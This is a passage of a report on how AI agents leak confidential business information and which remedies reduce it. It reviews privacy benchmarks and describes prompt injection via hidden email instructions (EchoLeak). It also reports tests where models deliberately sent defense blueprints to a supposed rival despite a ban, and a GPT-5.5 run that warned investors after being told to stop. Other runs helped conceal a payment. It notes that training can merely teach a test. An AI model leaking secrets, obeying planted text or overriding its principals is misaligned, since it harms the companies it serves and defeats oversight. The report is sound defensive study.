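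Tests for memorized text would hardly help, because a mathematical method has no fixed wording. More useful evidence would include the settings on Buckmaster's account, the dates of the model's training data, the record of who opened the prompts, and the instructions staff gave the agents. OpenAI holds nearly all of that. Buckmaster can show what the prompts contained and when they were sent. The blade supplier could show about as much if a rival's furnace began running at the same temperatures.

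## How assistants reveal secrets while carrying out tasks, and what reduces it

An agent can reveal the supplier's furnace schedule by putting it in an email, even if no provider ever trains a model on it. The usual cause is probably poor judgment about what the recipient should get. But outsiders can also plant instructions in text that an agent reads, and in some experiments models have disclosed documents deliberately. A remedy for one of these causes may do little about the others.

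### CI-Work

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the supplier's situation. It gave nine language models 125 workplace tasks, each ending in a message. The tasks divide evenly among five directions of communication: up to a superior, down to staff, sideways to a peer, diagonally across the organization, and out to an external party such as a client.

For each task, the agent can find four pieces of information that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not get. All eight concern the same topic, so a search tends to return both kinds. The sensitive items include trade secrets, source code, prices, unfinished proposals and personnel records.

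The researchers used no real company's files. When the agent searches an inbox, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 makes up the emails it finds, mixing harmless details with the sensitive ones. The agent then writes its message, and GPT-5.2 judges which of the eight items the message disclosed. This gives three measures:

- Leakage is the share of the sensitive items that the message disclosed.
- Violation is 1 if the message disclosed any sensitive item and 0 if it disclosed none.
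- Conveyance is the share of the needed items that the message included.

Suppose the supplier's engineer asks an agent to email the engine manufacturer about a late batch. The manufacturer needs the new delivery date, the batch number, the number of bent blades and the date of the re-inspection. The agent also finds four facts it should withhold: the holding temperature from the furnace schedule, the supplier's profit margin, a rival customer's order that took up furnace time, and an operator's sick leave. Its email includes three of the four needed facts, plus the holding temperature and the sick leave. Leakage is 50% (2 of 4), conveyance is 75% (3 of 4), and the task counts as a violation. If the agent handles a second task perfectly, its averages are 25% leakage, 50% violations and 87.5% conveyance.

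These measures count every item equally. The supplier could lose its contract over a leaked holding temperature, but that leak adds no more to the score than the sick leave does.

The table gives the results for six of the nine models, averaged over the five directions. The last column is calculated from the leakage and conveyance rates.

| Model | Leakage | Violations | Conveyance | Sensitive items leaked per 100 needed items conveyed |
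|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% | 12 |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% | 15 |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% | 28 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations of the nine models, but it also left out almost half of what the recipients needed. It may have searched too little or written too briefly, and either would reduce the chances of a leak by putting less information in its messages. For every 100 needed items it passed on, DeepSeek-R1 leaked about as many sensitive ones as GPT-5 did, so it doesn't seem to have been better than GPT-5 at telling needed items from sensitive ones.

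Across models and directions, higher conveyance correlated with more leakage (0.40) and more violations (0.39). Fu and colleagues call this a trade-off between privacy and usefulness, but it is a loose one, since a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 conveyed almost the same share of what people needed, but Grok-3 had twice as many violations, so a firm could choose GPT-4.1 over Grok-3 without losing much usefulness.

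On average, the nine models leaked about 8% of the sensitive items to external recipients and 20% to superiors. For trade secrets, this is better than the reverse, because a superior owes the company a duty of confidence and an outsider may not. Still, about 23% of the external tasks included at least one leak, and some models disclosed internal drafts to people outside the company.

The absolute rates depend on how the researchers built the test. They told the model that wrote the sensitive items to make each one a "trap". Half of the available items were sensitive, which is probably a larger share than in most real work. On the other hand, the judge tended to miss leaks. In 38 of the 43 cases where it disagreed with the majority of three human reviewers, the majority saw a leak and the judge did not.

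The reviewers also had to rely on ordinary office norms, so a model could get a perfect score on CI-Work and still break the blade supplier's nondisclosure agreement. Any two reviewers agreed on only 81% to 89% of the items.

### What made the leaks worse

Fu and colleagues then tested GPT-5 under different conditions. When they raised the number of items from one of each kind to twelve, violations became more common and the agent conveyed a smaller share of what the recipient needed. It also leaked a smaller share of the sensitive items, because there were many more of them. With longer documents, the agent conveyed more of what the recipient needed, but it also leaked more and committed more violations.

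Agents also leaked substantially more when users asked for a "thorough, concrete" message. When users also pointed to particular sources and facts, violations nearly doubled and conveyance fell. This second result is harder to interpret. In the published example, the user tells the agent to mention that a colleague's promotion may be delayed, so an agent that passes this on is following an order rather than failing to notice that the information is sensitive. The milder request is more worrying, since people ask for thorough emails all the time.

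Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models both conveyed and leaked more information. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models overlook sensitive details in long documents, while large ones find them and are more inclined to satisfy the user. This explanation is plausible, but three models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason reduced violations only slightly.

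### Newer models

The models tested in CI-Work are now old. In October 2026, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones on 936 tasks in 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each model ran in one or more frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. A task counted as a leak if at least one protected detail reached somebody who should not have it.

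Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's framework, Claude Code, leaked secrets least often, but still did so on 32.5% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra leaked on 36.9% in a framework called OpenClaw and on 45.0% in OpenAI's framework. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked on 94.4%. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so a manager who checked only whether the work got done would see little difference between them.

Guo and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions to invite oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that could stand on its own, and then kept only the tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had leaked. Their leak rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents leak in ordinary use, and they don't show that models have got worse since CI-Work. The comparison between agents is more useful, although choosing tasks that an OpenAI model failed may bias it against newer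 OpenAI models if they share that model's weaknesses.

Claude Opus 5 leaked secrets on 43.6% of tasks in the OpenClaw framework, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code. The supplier therefore can't rely on a score for the model alone and should test the product it plans to use.

The kind of information mattered even more. On average, the agents leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of US social security numbers, but 85% of personal preferences and 77% of booking details. The agents seem to protect information that looks secret. A furnace schedule looks like a table of ordinary numbers, so an agent may well treat it more like a hotel booking than a credit card. AgentCIScope doesn't test this, because it covers personal data under privacy laws, not trade secrets.

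### Agents that read the screen

Computer-use agents operate ordinary applications much as a person does, so they see a lot of information unrelated to the task. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 models on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with six applications, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Some scenarios put private items next to the ones the agent needed. Others used a vague request, such as "summarise my list", or a recipient for whom part of the content was inappropriate.

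Twelve of the 15 models leaked on more than half of the scenarios. Here too, the researchers searched for situations that made other models leak, and advise readers to treat the results as a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6% of the tasks and leaked on 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2% and leaked on 13.7%.

GPT-5.4 appeared almost as discreet as Claude, with leaks on 18.8% of scenarios, but it had refused 41.9% of them. Goel and Gurevych correct for this by dividing the leakage rate by the share of tasks that the model attempted:

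18.8% ÷ (100% − 41.9%) = 32.4%

When GPT-5.4 did the work, it leaked confidential information about a third of the time. Counting only the cases where the model did the work raises Claude Opus 4.7's leak rate slightly, from 13.7% to 14.0%.

In most of these tests, the models received the contents of the applications as text. When they had to work through the live interface, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 8 of 10. The samples are small, but nothing in them suggests that the text version exaggerates the problem.

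Some of the leaks are debatable. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send a colleague what remained. It sent all 12 entries, including ones about a plumber and a vet. This was arguably what the user had asked for, though a human assistant would probably have left out the entry about the vet. In another run, which was much worse, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a peer.

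### Memory carried between jobs

An assistant with memory can leak information long after the task it was shared for. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each. They put all of a person's details into the model's memory and asked it to write messages for about 45 purposes, such as booking a medical checkup or asking for investment advice. The person's blood pressure belongs in the first message but not the second.

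The researchers counted a detail as violated if the model revealed it even once where it did not belong. For GPT-5, the share of violated details was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when they ran every prompt five times, because the model leaked different details on different runs.

A small chance of a leak in each message adds up over many messages. If the chance of leaking a detail in one message is p, the chance of leaking it at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of including the holding temperature in each message to a customer. Over 40 messages, it has a 33% chance of leaking the temperature at least once. If the supplier had tested the assistant on five messages before buying it, the supplier would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing the leak.

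The models usually picked the right subject area and then included the wrong details from it. An agent writing a supplier's quotation for one engine manufacturer could make the same mistake by correctly recalling the supplier's experience with similar blades and then naming the competitor that ordered them. Larger models did better than small ones up to a point, unlike in CI-Work. Telling the models to be careful about privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing.

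Additional training can worsen leaks from an assistant's memory. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that, after fine-tuning for helpfulness, brought up a remembered inheritance dispute in a visa application. A supplier that fine-tunes an assistant to be more forthcoming should therefore retest it for leaks.

An agent shared by colleagues can also leak secrets between them. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each piece of information suited the task and, separately, which users were allowed to see it. The supplier needs both tests, because an engineer working for one customer may have a good use for the other customer's drawing. Better system design reduced the leaks, but even leading models did not reliably restrict information to the users allowed to have it.

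### Requests and planted instructions from outsiders

Agents increasingly deal with other companies' agents, which may ask for more information than they need. In *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026), assistants arranged travel, insurance and house purchases with an outside agent that was trying to extract private information. The outside agent gave a plausible reason for each request. For example, it might say that knowing a client's retirement plans would help it find a suitable house. Depending on the model, 37% to 88% of these attempts succeeded, and more capable models generally leaked more.

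Some requests called for a less detailed answer rather than a refusal. An estate agent needs to know that the buyers want a guest room, but not that the wife's parents visit every month from Vancouver. Similarly, a company quoting for a new furnace needs the maximum temperature and the batch size. It doesn't need the sequence of temperatures and times, even if its agent says the full schedule would help it recommend the best model.

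Secrets are harder to protect in negotiations, because the other side has a legitimate role and opposing interests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that contextual norms and fixed privacy filters don't capture this situation. For instance, the engine manufacturer's buyer can legitimately discuss the price of a blade with the supplier's agent while steering the conversation towards the lowest price the supplier would accept.

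Outsiders can also plant instructions in a document, web page or email that an agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the retrieved text in the same prompt and may treat the planted text as an order, even though OpenAI's Model Spec gives such text no authority.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send out data from the recipient's files without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

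Such an attack can steal a secret only if the agent can read the secret, read text from outsiders and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft. The supplier could let one agent browse the web without access to its drawings, and let another work on the drawings with no way to contact anyone outside.

### The blueprint test

In the experiments so far, the agents leaked by mistake or because somebody tricked them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would leak on purpose. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional military contractor's email. Each model could read confidential defense blueprints and send messages without approval.

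In one version, the instructions gave the model the goal of serving American interests. The model then learned from the company's emails that a new executive was taking the company in a more global direction. It received a request for the blueprints, supposedly from a rival company that shared the model's goal. The researchers made clear that nobody would shut down or restrict the model, so it had no reason to leak the blueprints to protect itself.

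All 16 models sent the blueprints at least some of the time, over 100 runs each. Claude Sonnet 3.6 and two Gemini 2.5 models did so every time, GPT-4.1 in 99% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 57%. The lowest rates were 6% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models had no good evidence that the message came from the rival.

Without the conflicting goal or any threat to replace the model, only one run, by Llama 4 Maverick, ended in disclosure. So these models could recognize a request for secrets as improper, but the goal led them to override that judgment. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described its disclosure as a breach of corporate confidentiality that was justified by national security.

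An explicit ban reduced leaks only modestly. In a version with both a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints 96% of the time. When it was also instructed not to disclose confidential information to anyone outside the company, it still leaked them 75% of the time.

The scenario is contrived, as the researchers acknowledge. They deliberately closed off the honest ways of pursuing the goal, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Still, Claude Opus 4's leakage rate ranged from 2% to 84% when only the goal changed. An assistant that drafts emails for a blade supplier doesn't need a sweeping mission, and giving it one may weaken the confidentiality rule next to it.

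### Later tests of deliberate disclosure

Newer Claude models seem to do much better. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on Anthropic's agentic-misalignment evaluation. The new training data included stories in which fictional AI characters behave well under similar pressure and explain why. But a zero could mean only that a model has learned the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on older models in which training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalized better.

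*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports this progress for the original blackmail scenarios, which Anthropic ran alongside the blueprint test. The progress is therefore weak evidence of what a current model would do with the blueprints.

Lynch and colleagues found new failures in newer models, including some that involve confidential files. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a startup founder who is closing his company. Marcus has paid himself $35,000 and wants to send investors a notice that leaves out the payment. In some runs, GPT-5.5 helped him hide it. In another run, GPT-5.5 sent facts from his files to the company's lawyer and, after Marcus had told it to stop, warned the investors not to rely on the notice.

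Although many people would sympathize with the warning, an agent that has misread the files could expose an innocent company's secrets, and nobody can take the message back. Lynch and colleagues think that refusing to help any further is safer, and both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution support this view. The case of the inspector at the blade supplier who wants help reporting false certificates is different, because a person has weighed the evidence and decided to report it.

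These results suggest that a model with good intentions can still disclose confidential information. They can't show how common such disclosures are, because each model had only twenty runs and the researchers had adjusted the scenarios until something went wrong.

### Checking each message before it goes out

Microsoft has worked on two remedies, one that checks what an agent is about to share and one that trains the model itself. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* calls the first PrivacyChecker. It requires no retraining and works in three steps:

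1. List every information flow in the planned message, using the five parameters of contextual integrity.
2. Decide whether to allow or withhold each one, and give a reason.
3. Apply any extra rules that the deployer has supplied, then write the message without the withheld items.

In the email about the late batch, the checker would allow the delivery date and block the holding temperature. If it wrongly treated the temperature as helping to explain the delay, a rule against sharing furnace settings outside the supplier should still keep it out of the email.

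Microsoft tested PrivacyChecker on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of mostly everyday situations. Leakage fell from 33.1% to 8.3% for GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft reports that the agents could still complete their tasks. PrivacyChecker was less effective in complicated work. When OpenAI's o3 used three live tools, leakage fell only from 28.6% to 16.7%.

A deployer can put the check in the agent's standing instructions, build it into particular tools, or run it as a separate gate. The separate gate seems by far the best choice against deliberate disclosure, because an agent that has convinced itself to send confidential blueprints could just as easily convince itself to approve the disclosure.

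A model that screens an assistant's messages for secrets needs information about what each message is for. Goel and Gurevych tested an outside model that removed sensitive content from finished messages without access to the task. It cut average leakage from 38% to 10%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 63% to 23% because the model also deleted information the recipient needed.

Instructions to the agent itself worked better. The most effective one was to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for them, before writing anything. Averaged over three models, leakage on attempted tasks fell from 52% to 16%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 63% to 86%.

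Fu and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a similar instruction, which asked GPT-5 to consider the sender, the recipient and each item before acting. Violations fell from 27.8% to 22.1%, but conveyance also fell, from 93.0% to 84.9%. Over 100 tasks with four items of each kind, the instruction would keep about 9 sensitive items out of messages, but also leave out about 33 that people needed. That trade-off might be worthwhile if the sensitive items are furnace schedules, but not if they are gossip.

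The two results may differ because the models behaved differently to begin with. GPT-5 already conveyed nearly everything in CI-Work, so more caution could only hurt. In the computer-use test, one of the three models had been refusing over 40% of the tasks, and a clear statement of what it could share may have made it more willing to act.

### Training on contextual norms

Microsoft's other remedy uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer scores well if it completes the task using only appropriate information, and loses points if it discloses anything else. Because the score also depends on completing the task, a model can't do well by simply withholding all information.

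For Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, the training reduced leakage on PrivacyLens from 52.9% to 33.9%, while helpfulness barely changed, from 2.37 to 2.30 out of 3. Two other models also improved, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. Its leakage was 18.2% before the training and 18.5% after. It had the lowest helpfulness score of the four, so its leakage may have been low from the start for the same reason as DeepSeek-R1's in CI-Work.

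A model that still leaks in a third of test cases is not safe to use unsupervised on a customer's drawings. Training on general norms also can't teach a model the terms of a particular nondisclosure agreement, but it requires no extra step each time the agent sends something.

The table sets the measured gains beside the costs. The studies used different tests and different models, so the rows can't rank the remedies.

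| Remedy | Source | Models | Leaks before and after | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction to withhold sensitive information | Fu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Violations 28% to 21% | Conveyance 93% to 81% |
| Instruction to consider sender, recipient and each item | Fu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Violations 28% to 22% | Conveyance 93% to 85% |
| Instruction to name the recipient and what suits them | Goel and Gurevych | Average of three | Leakage on attempted tasks 52% to 16% | Tasks completed 63% to 86% |
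| Outside filter that doesn't know the task | Goel and Gurevych | Average of three | Leakage on all tasks 38% to 10% | Tasks completed 63% to 23% |
| PrivacyChecker | Microsoft | GPT-4o | Leakage 33% to 8% | Agent could still complete its task |
| Reinforcement learning | Microsoft | Qwen2.5-14B | Leakage 53% to 34% | Helpfulness 2.37 to 2.30 out of 3 |

### Limiting what the agent can retrieve

One way to reduce leaks is to decide which data a job needs before the agent starts and give it access to nothing else, since an agent can't leak a file it never opened. *Loyal Agents* describes AirGapAgent, a system that limits an agent to task-relevant data so that a hostile outside application has little to extract. For the late-delivery email, the supplier could let the agent read the order and the production calendar but not the furnace records.

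This protects against all three causes of leaks because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment or intentions. CI-Work gives some indirect support, since violations became less common as the number of items on hand fell. The drawback is that a person or other software has to predict what the agent will need. If the manufacturer asks why the blades bent, an agent without the furnace records can't explain it, and an engineer will have to answer instead.

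Gomaa and colleagues doubt that filtering in advance is enough, because useful and private details often appear in the same document. The supplier's process sheet, for example, mixes dimensions, furnace settings and military data. Splitting it into three files would help more than telling the assistant to ignore two of the three kinds of information.

*Loyal Agents* also describes a design with two firewalls, one for incoming messages from outside agents and one for outgoing data. The design reduced successful attacks and leaks while maintaining the quality of the work.

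### Tracking labels on data

When a job requires the agent to read a secret, the supplier can use labels to control where the results go. Each file's label names its rights holder and the people who may receive it. Once the agent has read a file, everything it writes in that job inherits the label. If it reads both the blade drawing and the furnace schedule, its output may go only to people allowed by both labels. Before the agent sends an email or runs a web search, ordinary software checks the recipient against the labels and blocks the action unless every label allows that recipient.

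This is much like the rule in the logical version of contextual integrity that a transfer must satisfy every restricting norm. The comparison works even if a planted instruction has fooled the agent or the agent has decided to leak, because the agent takes no part in it. It also covers paraphrases and values converted to other units.

The main drawback is that labels spread. If the agent has read the furnace schedule while looking for the delivery date, the software will block an email that contains only the date. Someone then has to read the email and release it, or a second agent that has never seen the schedule has to write it. Labels also fail when people bypass them, for instance by retyping dimensions into a new spreadsheet.

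The benchmark studies above focused on instructions, filters and training, so they have no comparable figures for labels. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) takes a related approach that analyzes how information flows and assesses the consequences of a leak. Considering the consequences makes sense for the supplier, because leaking a holding temperature would be much worse for it than leaking a delivery date.

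The company should also decide how strictly to apply the labels. Strict blocking makes sense for the military variant, because a blocked email does little harm compared with an accidental release, which can break export law regardless of why the agent sent the file. Everyday project files need a looser setting, because engineers who have to approve every second email will soon approve them without reading.

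## Writing confidentiality rules for an assistant

Software can automatically block an email based on a file's label, but much of what an assistant handles has no label, so the assistant also needs instructions about whom it may tell. A developer can put these in a behavior specification, a written description of how its models should act. OpenAI's Model Spec is the best-known example. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on writing these documents and lists eight open problems.

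### The October 2025 text

Several rules in the version OpenAI published on October 27, 2025 affect what a model may pass on, though OpenAI seems to have written most of them for purposes other than protecting companies' secrets.

The privacy rule says models must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. In one example, a user asks for the home addresses and social security numbers of everyone at a company called Acme, and the model should leave those out. The rule would not cover a request for Acme's furnace settings, because they are not information about people.

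The rule on creators requires models to respect intellectual property rights. Lawyers often count trade secrets as intellectual property, so the rule could cover the furnace schedule. But its examples concern published works, so they don't help a model decide whether it may tell a customer a holding temperature.

Another rule prohibits revealing "privileged information", mainly things like a developer's hidden instructions and the model's private reasoning. A more general rule requires models to operate within the law, but that may not be enough to protect a client's drawing, because showing it to a subcontractor might breach a contract without breaking the law.

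The rule on side effects comes closest to what the blade supplier needs. Sending an email counts as a side effect, and so does a web request that contains "sensitive user data". The model should also consider whether the destination is trustworthy and whether it requests more data than the task requires. An agent that followed this rule would not put the alloy and holding temperature into a web search, though "user data" is an odd term for a drawing that the user has but doesn't own.

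For longer jobs, the model and the user should agree on a scope, which can include the data the agent may need. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields such as allowed tools, limits on those tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. The form has no field for who may receive the results. One would be easy to add, and would probably matter more than the cost limit for an agent that works on clients' files.

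### What changed in October 2026

The October 29, 2026 version is much more useful here. Cornelißen reports that its new section on context requires "contextual integrity". Information that is appropriate in a private answer may not belong in an email, a Slack message or a document. In OpenAI's example, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

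The same section covers memory. A model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and should weigh the context's usefulness against the risk that it is outdated, misunderstood or wrong for the audience. It should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference. If an engineer once sends a drawing to an inspection laboratory, the model shouldn't take that as permission to send the laboratory others. When a matter is sensitive or an action costly, the model should also state its assumption or ask. OpenAI's example is an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks before paying when the bank details have changed.

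*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October texts, describes two more changes that matter for clients. Besides following professional norms, models should now consider the people who appear in the work or rely on it. They also need explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm others more than social norms allow.

It's less clear whose permission the model needs. OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference. It could matter to a client such as the engine manufacturer, because the engineer can presumably permit side effects that harm the manufacturer.

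Neither 日本時事新聞 nor Cornelißen mentions a rule about company secrets in the new version, though neither article was written to find one. A sensible model could apply the rule behind the pregnancy example to a furnace schedule, so the gap is narrower than it was. The remaining gap seems to be information that belongs to a firm outside the conversation, when sharing it would break a promise but not clearly break a law. The model has reasons to hesitate, but no instruction that the absent firm's consent is the one that counts.

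### A draft clause

The clause below illustrates how a specification could fill the gap. It does not come from any developer's document. In it, "you" means the model.

1. Non-public technical or business information belongs to whoever is entitled to decide who may have it. That may be neither the user nor the company that deployed you.
2. Use the information only for the task for which you received it.
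3. Share it only with the person who gave it to you and with others who need it for that task. A request to write to someone is not permission to tell them everything relevant.
4. Do not carry it from one client's work into another's, even as a paraphrase or an unexplained suggestion.
5. Treat confidentiality notices and export markings as evidence of who owns the information and what limits apply. Text in a file can narrow the group of recipients but cannot widen it. A missing notice is not permission.
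6. Before giving the information to a new recipient, ask the user if you can't tell whether its owner has agreed. If nobody can answer, leave it out and tell the user that you did.

The first point gives the rights holder the role that the information's subject has in contextual integrity. Without this point, the model's instructions would cover only users and developers, which would leave out the engine manufacturer.

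The limit on use covers cases where the recipient stays the same. For example, an engineer who uploaded a drawing for a tolerance check may later want to use it in a quotation for a rival. A rule that limits only recipients wouldn't cover that.

The rule on sharing is deliberately loose, because an assistant that accepted only recipients the user had named would interrupt constantly. OpenAI's 2025 text warns that people who must confirm trivial actions get used to confirming everything. The sentence about writing to someone covers cases like the email about a late batch, where the engineer has chosen to email the customer but has not agreed to reveal the holding temperature.

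Text in a file can restrict what the assistant shares but can't authorize it to share more, because outsiders can plant text in files. A false "confidential" notice leads at worst to an unnecessary question, whereas a false "cleared for release" notice could expose the supplier's furnace schedule. Under this rule, the assistant will sometimes ask unnecessarily about a document that its owner did clear.

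When an agent is working overnight and nobody can answer its questions, leaving the information out is safer than sharing it, because the engineer can still send it in the morning. The agent should report the omission to the engineer, not the recipient, because a customer who reads "furnace settings withheld" learns that the settings had something to do with the delay.

The clause also needs a place in the Model Spec's ranking. At the user level, an engineer could set aside the customer's restrictions by typing a sentence. At the highest level, the supplier couldn't tell its own assistant that the whole blade team may see the schedule. The developer level seems best because it lets a company, but not its employees, adjust the clause, though the company could still misuse that power against a customer.

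### A deployer's instruction against a client's contract

Suppose the supplier's managers have told the assistant to use all past drawings when it estimates costs. An engineer asks for an estimate for a rival engine maker. The assistant finds the first manufacturer's drawing and, in the same folder, the agreement that limits the drawing's use to making that part.

Under the Model Spec's ranking, the managers' instruction has authority and the agreement has none, because the agreement is only a file. But the 2025 text allows a model to disregard an instruction it suspects is mistaken, and whoever wrote "all past drawings" was probably not thinking of this contract. Under the draft clause, too, the assistant would leave the drawing out and ask.

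If a manager replies that the company's lawyers have read the agreement and think it permits internal estimates, the assistant should generally accept that, because it can't settle a contract dispute and the company has taken responsibility for the answer. If the manager replies that the customer will never find out, the assistant should not use the drawing. The draft doesn't cover the case where the manager simply repeats the instruction. If the agreement exists only on paper, the assistant may have no sign that it should ask.

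### One consultant serving two rivals

A metallurgy consultant uses the same assistant to work for two competing engine manufacturers. The draft clearly forbids copying the first client's furnace temperatures into a report for the second. The draft is harder to apply if the consultant learned on the first job that a slower cooling stage stops blades from bending, and the second client's blades are bending too.

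A human consultant could often suggest slower cooling, since the law generally lets people keep the skill they gain from their work, though not their clients' secrets. The draft forbids an "unexplained suggestion" that comes from another client's work but doesn't define where skill ends and a secret begins. A strict reading would make the assistant pretend not to know some ordinary metallurgy. The assistant can also use a secret by avoiding a method. If it steers the second client away from an expensive trial because the first client's trial failed, the second client benefits from the first client's secret, even if the report never mentions it.

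The Model Spec gives reasons both for and against carrying information between conversations. 日本時事新聞 reports that models should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so users don't have to repeat themselves. That is fine for the consultant's preferred report format, but the same memory may also hold the temperatures.

The consultant could avoid most of this by giving each client a separate workspace with its own files and memory. An assistant has an advantage here over a person, who can't forget the first job before starting the second. If the assistant has no access to the first client's files or conversations and still suggests slower cooling, the suggestion can't have come from that material, unless its model was trained on it or the consultant hinted at the answer.

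### A secret that reveals a danger

An agent preparing certificates for a batch of blades sees in the furnace log that the blades spent half the required time at temperature. Under the draft, it can tell the user, who gave it the log. It should also refuse to write a false certificate, for reasons unrelated to confidentiality. If the user then tells it to drop the matter, under the draft it may not write to the aviation regulator.

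OpenAI's 2025 text leads to the same result. It forbids models from acting on their own initiative as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and lists whistleblowing as an example of such behavior. It also says that a model should do nothing when two of the strictest rules conflict.

This could leave dangerous blades in service. The main argument for accepting that risk is that an agent may have misread the log, and such mistakes would add up. If agents reviewed a million sound batches and wrongly reported one in 10,000 to regulators, they would make 100 false accusations and disclose an innocent company's secrets each time.

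The draft doesn't settle whether the agent may tell the supplier's own quality department. The user hasn't named the department as a recipient, but it belongs to the same company, which has good reason to want to know. The deployer should resolve this by naming a safety contact in advance, though that won't work in a small firm where the owner wants the false certificate.

Information may not stay confidential even if the model discloses nothing. OpenAI automatically monitors for misuse and, after human review, may refer a case to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. A blade that might crack in three years would not clearly meet that standard.

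### What a colleague told the assistant

The supplier's blade team shares one assistant. A day-shift engineer asks what the night-shift metallurgist told it about the furnace.

The answer may include facts the engineer needs, such as a burner running hot. The metallurgist may also have mentioned a medical appointment or drafted a complaint about the engineer. The draft rule lets the assistant share information with people who need it for the same task, which covers the burner but excludes the appointment and the complaint. It doesn't settle the many cases in between, such as a half-formed theory that the metallurgist wasn't ready to show anyone.

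The Model Spec's rules for conflicting instructions could make this worse. In the 2025 text, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. That works when one person changes their mind. But in a group conversation, if the metallurgist says "keep this between us" and the engineer later says "tell me", a literal reading favors the engineer. OpenAI probably didn't intend this result, which follows from treating "the user" as a single person.

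Under the 2026 version, as Cornelißen describes it, a model should also fully and accurately answer questions about how it used context, and must not say that something was deleted or forgotten unless it knows that. So the assistant can't protect the metallurgist by claiming to remember nothing. It can say that it doesn't repeat private conversations, but it has to say this every time. If it declined only when it had something to hide, the engineer could infer that from the refusal.

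The deployer can prevent many confidentiality problems by deciding which conversations are shared and telling staff before they type anything. A manager investigating misconduct should use the company's process for opening its logs, where somebody can check the manager's authority, instead of asking the assistant.

### Fixed rules or trained judgment

A developer can write detailed rules about disclosure or train a model to judge each case well. OpenAI's Model Spec has come to represent the first approach and Anthropic's constitution for Claude the second, although both companies use some of each. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes an earlier version of the Spec that combined a five-level chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance. Mowshowitz thinks the October 2026 revision, if anything, widened the contrast with Claude's more character-based constitution.

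OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the fullest defense of explicit rules. It argues that people need a public text to tell whether a model's behavior is a mistake or what the developer intended. Intelligence alone can't settle questions of value, so if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide what that meant and nobody else could debate it. A model also rarely has information about the user's full situation, what will happen to its answer, or which other safeguards exist.

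That last point is especially strong for confidentiality, since a model's intelligence can't make up for not having seen a nondisclosure agreement. Rules also help people outside the conversation. The engine manufacturer can read a rule about clients' drawings and use it to decide whether to let its suppliers use the assistant, but it has no practical way to inspect a model's judgment.

The best argument for judgment is that no list of rules can cover every way of revealing a secret. To catch an email that explains the bent blades in too much detail, the assistant has to understand what the recipient could infer and why the supplier would mind. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues also give some evidence that training in judgment carries over better to new situations.

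OpenAI doesn't expect rules to capture everything important about a model's behavior, and it thinks trust will depend more on dispositions such as avoiding bad surprises. In its announcement of the October 2026 version, the company says models should use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation.

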